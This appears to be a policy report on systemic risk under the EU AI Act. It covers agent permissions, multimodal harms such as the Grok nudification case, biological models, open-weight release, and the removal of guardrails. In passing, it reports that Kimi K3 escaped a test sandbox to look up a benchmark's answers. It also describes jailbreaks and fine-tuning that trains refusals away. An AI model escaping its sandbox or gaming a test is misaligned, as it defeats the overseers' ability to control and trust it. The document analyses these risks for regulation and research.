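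The provider can't set the €500 cap. It also can't foresee every tool, since customers can write new ones. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" could cover payment tools in general, but hardly one company's internal program with access to its engineers' computers. Rules for the companies that deploy agents, and for the banks and other services the agents use, can govern these permissions directly. For example, a bank can require a second confirmation for a large transfer without knowing whether a person or a model requested it.

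Binance's repairs were of this second kind. According to Muncaster, the exchange rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, cancelled engineers' credentials and tightened the controls on its wallets. The article doesn't name the model behind the tool. Even if that model came from a provider with duties under Article 55, the provider would have had little chance of preventing the theft, because Binance controlled the relevant permissions.

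Such a provider might still have to report its part in a serious incident, and would need the customer's records to do so. Samwald and colleagues warn that the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the incident, so they want providers to set up ways of tracking it beforehand. For an agent with tools, that means agreeing with customers on what to log and how long to keep it, since the provider may have the model's requests but only the customer knows what its software did with them.

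## New and combined types of input and output

A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images, sound, video or biological sequences. Recital 110 lists "novel or combined modalities" directly after access to tools, and the two factors overlap. A chatbot's model can generate a picture itself or call a separate image generator as a tool, and the user may not notice the difference.

A model that handles several modalities works with all of them as lists of numbers. Software splits text into tokens and pictures into small squares, then converts each token or square into one of these lists. The model processes the lists together, so a word in a question about a picture can change how the model interprets part of that picture.

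The lawmakers didn't explain why they wrote "novel or combined". There are three separate claims that could justify it:

- A new modality makes new kinds of harm possible.
- A combination of modalities can do more than the same modalities can do separately.
- Guardrails built for one modality may not work for another.

### Sexual images made with Grok

A model that generates images can go beyond describing a real person naked and produce a picture that looks like a photograph of them. A model that generates speech can imitate a manager asking an employee to pay a bill. Anyone can make that request by email, but many people would take their manager's voice on the phone as proof of who is calling. This kind of fraud should become harder as people learn that voices are easy to fake, but a sexual image can still humiliate the person in it when everyone knows it is fake.

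The clearest case so far involves Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and tell it in a few words to undress them. Some of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

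In mid-January 2026, members of the European Parliament called for a ban on nudification apps. X announced changes, but they didn't apply to Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report summarised in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). The Commission opened an investigation of X the same month, and it was still open in early December.

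The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the systemic risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentions Grok as a risk. One classifies the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

### The ban that applies from 2 December 2026

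Before the Digital Omnibus, EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency, Euronews explained in May. Lawmakers used the Omnibus to add an explicit ban on nudification apps to the AI Act. Parliament adopted the whole package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reported. The ban applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

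The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. A provider breaks the law in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
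- The system foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical changes, and the provider hasn't built in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A user breaks the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies face a maximum of the lower figure.

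The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* bans a use of image generation, but according to its recitals, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images, video and audio. Virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations remain legal if they show no intimate parts or the person has consented. Safeguards suggested in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse.

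The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but the websites matter because people can use them to make the same kind of image without using X.

### How much was due to the platform

If Grok had been unable to edit images, its users could have generated sexual text about real people, but no pictures. Image editing was therefore necessary for this harm, but it doesn't fully explain its scale. A user of a separate website has to find it, upload a photo and then look for somewhere to share the result. X had the photos, the editing tool and the audience in one place. Hacker and colleagues, who list the integration of models into platforms as one of their levels of systemic risk, call the case a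 "nearly perfect example".

Safeguards also mattered, because a model that can edit photos can still refuse to undress people. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of the year. Even if each of the 23,000 images had been requested by a different user, those users would make up only about one in 3,600. On a service of that size, a safeguard that stops nearly everyone can still let through thousands of images.

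The image modality probably made this kind of harm possible, while the platform and the weak safeguards explain most of its extent. Separating these factors more exactly would require figures on how many images the separate websites produce and how far those images spread. The distinction also matters legally because, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out, the Digital Services Act can reach Grok as part of X but not a nudification app that belongs to no platform. The new ban applies to both.

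### Pictures and text in the laboratory

Combining modalities could be especially useful to someone whose experiment has failed. A beginner may not know which details to describe, but a photo of the dish could show the model something the beginner overlooked.

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test has questions that combine pictures and text about laboratory methods and the causes of failed experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the official one.

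Current models do far better than the experts. The top scores below come from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested OpenAI's newest model before its release.

| | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.1% or 21.6%, depending on the report |
| Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 58% |
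| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% |

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that is harder to solve with shortcuts, so its original score probably doesn't depend much on them. SecureBio left out questions that the model refused to answer, so the scores measure only its accuracy on the questions it answered. An ordinary user may get much less help.

These results show that models are good at questions with pictures and text, but they don't show that the combination adds anything beyond its parts. To test that, a researcher would have to give the same model the same questions in four ways: with both the text and the picture, with only one of them, and with neither (just the list of possible answers). The extra effect of the combination is

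score with both − score with text − score with picture + score with neither

Suppose a model scores 60% with both the text and the picture, 25% with only the text, 10% with only the picture and 5% with neither. The text alone adds 20 points to the score with neither, and the picture alone adds 5, so the model would score 30% with both if these effects simply added up. The other 30 points come from the combination. If the model instead scored 57% with only the text, adding the picture would raise the score by just 3 points, and a high score on the test would be little evidence of how well the model combines modalities.

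*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review that focuses on the gap between such test scores and real-world risk. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyses participants' transcripts from the 2025 trial in which models made no detectable difference to novices' main results. The analysis found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. It also found that newer models give more accurate advice, so the trial may understate what a novice could do with one now.

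### A model that works with proteins

ESM3 is a model for designing proteins, made by the company EvolutionaryScale. It handles three modalities: a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user enters what is known about a protein, and the model fills in the rest. This can help researchers design vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

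Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that providers of such models should have to assess and reduce this danger under the AI Act. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from first intention to release of the pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

Small improvements at several steps can together make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each of the seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time (0.5^7). If a model raises four of those chances to 75%, the attack succeeds about 4% of the time, five times as often. But if one of the other steps, such as getting materials and a laboratory, has only a 1% chance, the same help raises the attack's chance of success from about 0.016% to 0.08%. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings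 are subjective and that they treat these practical obstacles as a single step. They also cite researchers who doubt that today's biological models add much real-world risk.

One legal argument is that the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model may be broad enough to cover ESM3. The model can predict a protein's structure, design a new protein or identify what a protein does, with little retraining for each task. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The argument also draws on the mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII.

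The objection is that ESM3 is too narrow, because all these tasks concern proteins. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." It gives models for chess, weather and physical systems as examples that don't qualify. Qureshi and colleagues accept that ESM3 doesn't seem to be covered currently, although the guidelines aren't binding.

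Compute may be a further obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest version, which anyone can download, was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 1.4 billion parameters would need only about 6.5 × 10^21. The published figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that is easiest to misuse is also well below the Commission's threshold of 10^23.

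The objection is convincing as a reading of "general-purpose", but it has no bearing on whether ESM3 is dangerous. A specialised model could be more useful for one step of an attack than a general-purpose chatbot. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. Two of their other suggestions seem to fit the problem better, because neither requires a definition of "general-purpose" so broad that it also covers weather models. Lawmakers could let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, or regulate biological models in a separate law, such as the proposed European Biotech Act.

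The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII is still useful under the narrow reading. A language model that could also read and write such sequences would clearly be general-purpose, and it could explain its designs to someone who didn't understand them.

### Guardrails for one modality

A model trained to refuse a typed request may not refuse the same request in a photo of a handwritten note or in a recording. A filter that checks only text can't check the photo or the recording.

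Combinations are harder still to filter, because inputs that are harmless separately can make a harmful request together. For example, a user might send a photo of a lock and ask, "How do I open this?", but the lock may be on someone else's door. A filter has to check the text and image together to detect the problem, and even then it may not be able to determine whose door it is. Developers therefore need to test their safeguards on each modality and on the combinations that people are likely to use.

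### A weak sign of risk

Most frontier models now handle several modalities, so this ability is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose 10 of the 50 models a regulator has to check are dangerous. All 10 can interpret images, but so can 36 of the other 40. A model picked at random from the 50 has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it can interpret images, the chance rises only to 10 in 46, or about 22%.

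Many combinations are also useful. A blind person can point a phone at a letter and have a model read it aloud, or ask which of two tins contains tomatoes. To do this, the model must handle images, text and speech, and a fraudster might want much the same combination.

A regulator can learn more from a rare modality than from a common one. If 3 of the 10 dangerous models and only 1 of the other 40 could design proteins, a model with that ability would have a 75% chance of being dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate one reason for the word "novel" in Recital 110. A new modality deserves attention while few models have it and it has had little testing. Once nearly every model has it, a regulator learns more from checking what each model does with it and which safeguards the provider has built.

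## Release and distribution

The effectiveness of a provider's safeguards depends partly on who holds a copy of the model, which the provider decides through its release strategy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common division of models into open and closed "a false dichotomy" because developers have several options in between.

### From internal use to full openness

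*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing a model by openness, from models that only their developer can use to models that anyone can download along with their training data and code. Most of the control over a model passes from the developer to its users when people can download the weights, which are the trained parameters.

| Release | Who can monitor use | Who can change the model | Can the developer cut off a user? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
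|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Developer | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| Selected partners, on the developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted app | Developer | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| Programming interface (API) | Developer sees requests; customers see their own users | Developer, and customers as far as it lets them | Yes, but often only a whole customer | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with enough hardware | No | No |
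| Weights, data and code | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with enough hardware, who can also retrain it from scratch | No | No |

A developer can also limit downloads of a model's weights to approved people. Solaiman considers this unreliable, because the developer can't fully monitor recipients, who can pass the weights on. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, since their developers keep the training data and code private.

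In a staged release, a developer widens access over time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. During that time, OpenAI and outside partners studied possible harms. A developer can open a closed model later, but it can't reverse an open release.

### Theft and imitation

Theft of a model's weights amounts to a release against the provider's will. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

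A public leak of a model's weights has much the same effect as an open release, except that the developer hasn't prepared for it. If a thief keeps the weights secret, fewer people can misuse them, but the developer may never learn that the thief is running the model. This kind of theft brings some of the risks of an open release without the benefits to researchers and small companies.

A model's size slows a thief only a little. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte per parameter, a thief could copy a model of that size in a little over six hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the provider limited outgoing data from the servers that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the theft would take 32 days, giving staff more time to notice it.

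A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If he is right, some of a closed model's ability can end up in an open one without anyone breaking into the provider's servers.

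### Why open weights are said to raise risk

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it, see what they do with it or stop them from altering it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call these risks "distinct" and "irreversible". They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models, so this is partly an admission by a developer with an interest in openness.

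If a downloaded model has a flaw, each user has to install the correction. If 95% of 1,000 hospitals did so, 50 would still have the flaw.

When people run their own copy of a model, the developer can't spot patterns of misuse or trace an attack back to a user. A company that hosts an image generator can put a watermark in every picture, but people who run their own copy can leave it out. They can also train away the model's safeguards and share the result, so one skilled person can do the work for many others.

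Hardware limits some of this misuse. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Other attackers could rent access from a company that hosts the model, but that company could monitor them. But this protection doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

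Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. The exclusion is partly a matter of definition, since they count correlated failures of products built on the same open model as accidents. Loss of control is harder to dismiss. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers. A provider could pause a hosted model that kept doing this, but nobody could pause every copy of a downloaded one.

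### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims about a model and test it with the same tools an attacker would have. Some research into how models work internally requires access to the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which warns about the risks of open models, uses open weights in some of its safety research.

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. The developer can't change the model without warning or switch it off. Access to hosted models is less certain. In 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A European hospital that depended on either model would have had to stop using it, regardless of its contract.

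Releasing model weights openly also spreads power. If only a few companies have the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. With open weights, other companies can compete, and people can adapt a model to a language that a large American or Chinese developer has no commercial reason to support.

Open release also helps defenders against cyberattacks. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

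Most of these benefits don't require the newest model. A hospital that wants to keep its records private could summarise them with last year's model, while the hacking risk comes mainly from the most capable models. Defence against hacking is the main exception, because a defender with an older model may miss flaws that an attacker finds with a newer one. The dispute is therefore about a small number of models, and Tse and colleagues limit their framework to those near the frontier for much the same reason.

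### Marginal risk

Supporters and critics of open release can agree to judge a release by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted anyone who warns about open models to name a threat, then examine existing risks and defences, what the model adds, and how easily defenders could respond.

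In October 2026, Epoch AI published a finding that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Epoch AI did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

1. **Threat.** When programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code is public before the update reaches users. A criminal can work out the flaw from the correction and attack people in the meantime.
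2. **Existing means.** A skilled programmer can do this by hand. Others can try a closed model, whose provider may block them, or an older open model, which will fail more often.
3. **Existing defences.** Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can send out updates quickly, and closed-model providers can watch for suspicious requests.
4. **What the release adds.** The attack becomes cheap, needs less skill, and can take place where no provider sees it.
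5. **New defences.** Mozilla can run the same model on its own fixes, find out which ones are easiest to exploit, and send those out first.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why each step matters. Suppose 100 criminal groups want to do this. Ten have a programmer who can, and another 15 can manage it with an older open model, so 25 can do it without the new model. With the new model, 60 can, so the release has added 35 groups. If the release also leads Mozilla to send out fixes so fast that half of the 60 run out of time, 30 succeed, and the release has added only 5.

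Developers now assess how much an open-weight release would add to what is already available. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it measured the model's practical knowledge of biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. On this measure, the release added little because attackers could already download similar models.

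Moonshot applied a related rule to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It didn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, so it removed security-related material from two stages of training. It then had the model write attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The results come from Moonshot's own test, as reported by Maier and Constantin:

| Model | Tasks solved |
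|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the model's score by only 9.5 points, but that moved it from above DeepSeek's model to below it. K3.1 Pro therefore adds nothing over the best rival open model in the table, though it adds almost 48 points over Moonshot's previous model. Maier notes that nobody outside Moonshot can check the company's claim that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

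That claim also uses a weak baseline. Attackers can use a closed model only behind its provider's safeguards, so an open model that matches it can still add a lot of risk. Comparisons with other open models can also mislead, because every developer can say that its model adds little to the previous release. Ten releases that each add 5 points add 50 together, and nobody can reverse any of them. A regulator should therefore also ask how much all the open releases of the past year have added together.

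### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two releases. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched closed models from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks.

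CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3. On the 32-step simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better, with results similar to those of Claude Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security measures (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

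| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months to the release of the weights |

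A reasonable estimate of the gap for hacking is four to seven months. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so it has narrowed, but AISI's latest results suggest it has stayed roughly the same since July.

The gap in general ability changes with each new model release. K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the leader, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By 4 December the model was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

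Benchmarks may also overstate the capabilities of open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. AISI, however, thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get their best performance.

Open models come from too many developers for one company or government to stop their release. The open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, and from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the West. Some open models are not close to the frontier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about nine points lower on Epoch AI's index of general ability than GPT-5, which the company released two days later. But if a developer restricts a dangerous ability, some open model will probably have the same ability within about half a year.

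### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

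Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. About five months after that report, and about seven months after the launch of Mythos Preview, Moonshot published the weights of a model that matched the newer Mythos 5 on AISI's networks.

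Those seven months helped only to the extent that defenders used them to fix flaws. Anthropic's figure is the number of flaws found, not the number fixed, and the company says that checking, disclosing and fixing them is now the bottleneck. If the partners started with 10,000 flaws and fixed 1,000 a month, 3,000 would remain when the open model arrived. If they fixed 1,500 a month, none would remain, so faster repairs can help as much as a longer delay.

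Each published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that they can exploit it cheaply with an open model. People who install updates late could therefore be in more danger than before.

Restricted release also gives one company a lot of power over who can defend themselves. Anthropic gave priority to organisations whose failure could affect huge numbers of people, which makes sense when only 200 can take part. But it estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools. A small hospital outside the programme benefits only if its suppliers take part or someone fixes the shared software it uses.

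How much a delay helps depends on the threat. Six months is enough to fix many software flaws but probably too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine, so restricting a model with dangerous biological skills would help less unless the delay were much longer.

Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This arrangement requires the developer to host the model, since it can't monitor or exclude users who run their own copies.

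Open-weight developers can still release models in stages. Even a short period of hosted access gives outsiders a chance to find a serious problem before the release becomes permanent. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint test on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have changed that plan. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

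### Open models under the AI Act

Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download counts as placing it on the EU market. The developer is the provider, even if another company runs the repository.

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties, including preparing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

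Many leading open models may fall outside the presumption of systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24, both below the threshold of 10^25. The Commission could still classify such models as posing systemic risk because of their capabilities, but it would have to make the case itself if the provider didn't notify it.

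A downloadable model also doesn't automatically count as open source. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, although it may include proportionate safety restrictions. A licence that requires large users to buy separate commercial rights doesn't qualify. Kimi K3's licence imposes commercial obligations on companies that offer the model as a service and earn above a certain amount, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Moonshot therefore probably couldn't rely on the exemption for that model, whether or not it carries systemic risk.

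The Commission's power to order a recall is much weaker for an open model, because people can keep and share the copies they already have, so the risk assessment before release matters more. Under the Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues, the information signatories gather on a risk may include the capabilities of other models on the market, which they would need to estimate marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to act at lower levels of dangerous capability, since they can't add safeguards after release.

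A developer outside the EU can state clearly that its model may not be distributed or used there. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would have to assess the risks of a model it didn't train, possibly without access to the training data.

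## Removal of guardrails

Anyone who downloads a model can remove most of its guardrails, the measures that stop it from helping users cause harm. Recital 110 mentions the "potential" to remove them, so a model can carry this risk before anyone has removed them.

### Four layers of protection

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. The provider may already have closed the user's account because of earlier requests. If not, a filter, often a smaller model, can check the question before the main model receives it. The main model has been trained to refuse such questions. If it answers anyway, its answer may be of little use because the developer left the relevant papers out of the training data. Another filter can block the answer before the user sees it, and the provider's monitoring may flag the conversation later.

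| Layer | What the developer or provider does | What happens when someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out dangerous material | The gap remains until someone trains the model on that material |
| Refusals | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | They remain at first, but are cheap to train away |
| Filters | Checks questions and answers with separate software | They work only if the new holder runs them |
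| Accounts and monitoring | Checks customers, looks for misuse and bans people | They disappear unless a company hosts the copy and does this itself |

A developer can publish its filters together with the weights, but users can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Only the training data and the refusals are part of the model itself.

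### Evading a guardrail and removing it

A user can evade a model's guardrails with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give a forbidden answer. The jailbreak doesn't change the model, so other users still face the same guardrails, and the provider can block the jailbreak once it knows about it. Some jailbreaks are "universal", meaning they work for a wide range of forbidden requests.

Removing a guardrail means changing the model or the software around it. The altered model then answers harmful requests without specially worded prompts, and so does every copy of it. Customers can also remove guardrails from a hosted model if its provider lets them train it further, though the provider can inspect their training data and shut down the altered model.

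Removing guardrails usually takes little effort. Davies (2025) of AISI reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Researchers have tried to train finished models to refuse harmful requests, or to lack knowledge of a dangerous subject, in ways that further training can't undo. The inventors of these methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of hostile training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps (rounds of adjustments to the model's parameters). The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

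### The argument about released models

The case for treating removable guardrails as a source of risk has three premises:

1. A guarded model may have dangerous abilities that its guardrails stop people from using.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the guardrails.
3. Someone who wants to do harm will remove them, or will get a copy from someone who has.

If all three are true, a developer should judge the risk of releasing the weights by what the model can do without guardrails.

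The second premise is the best supported. Casper and colleagues state that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this harder.

Bengio and colleagues qualify the third premise by noting that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But one skilled person can share an altered copy with all the others, and this already happens. Casper and colleagues report that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

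Whether the first premise is true depends on the model. A model that refuses a dangerous request may or may not be able to carry it out, and the only way to find out is to test the model without its guardrails.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could collect specialist data and train an existing model further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

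They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

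On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The altered version did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this capability.

The altered model was still not much better than existing models. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

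The hacking version hardly improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there was no hidden ability to uncover. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too early. Neither the hacking version nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

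OpenAI has an interest in concluding that its model was safe to release. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did: their training data was fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and they didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they also didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

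The test supports the argument's method because it found the risk small based on what the model couldn't do, not on its guardrails. The finding therefore doesn't apply to stronger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, does well on simulated company networks, whereas gpt-oss failed on much easier ones. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

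### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals cannot expose dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. An attacker has to teach it that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how long that takes. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

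The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version, used in the last phase of training, removed only those that a small model selected from these documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtered models performed far worse than the unfiltered one on the removed subjects and equally well on unrelated tests.

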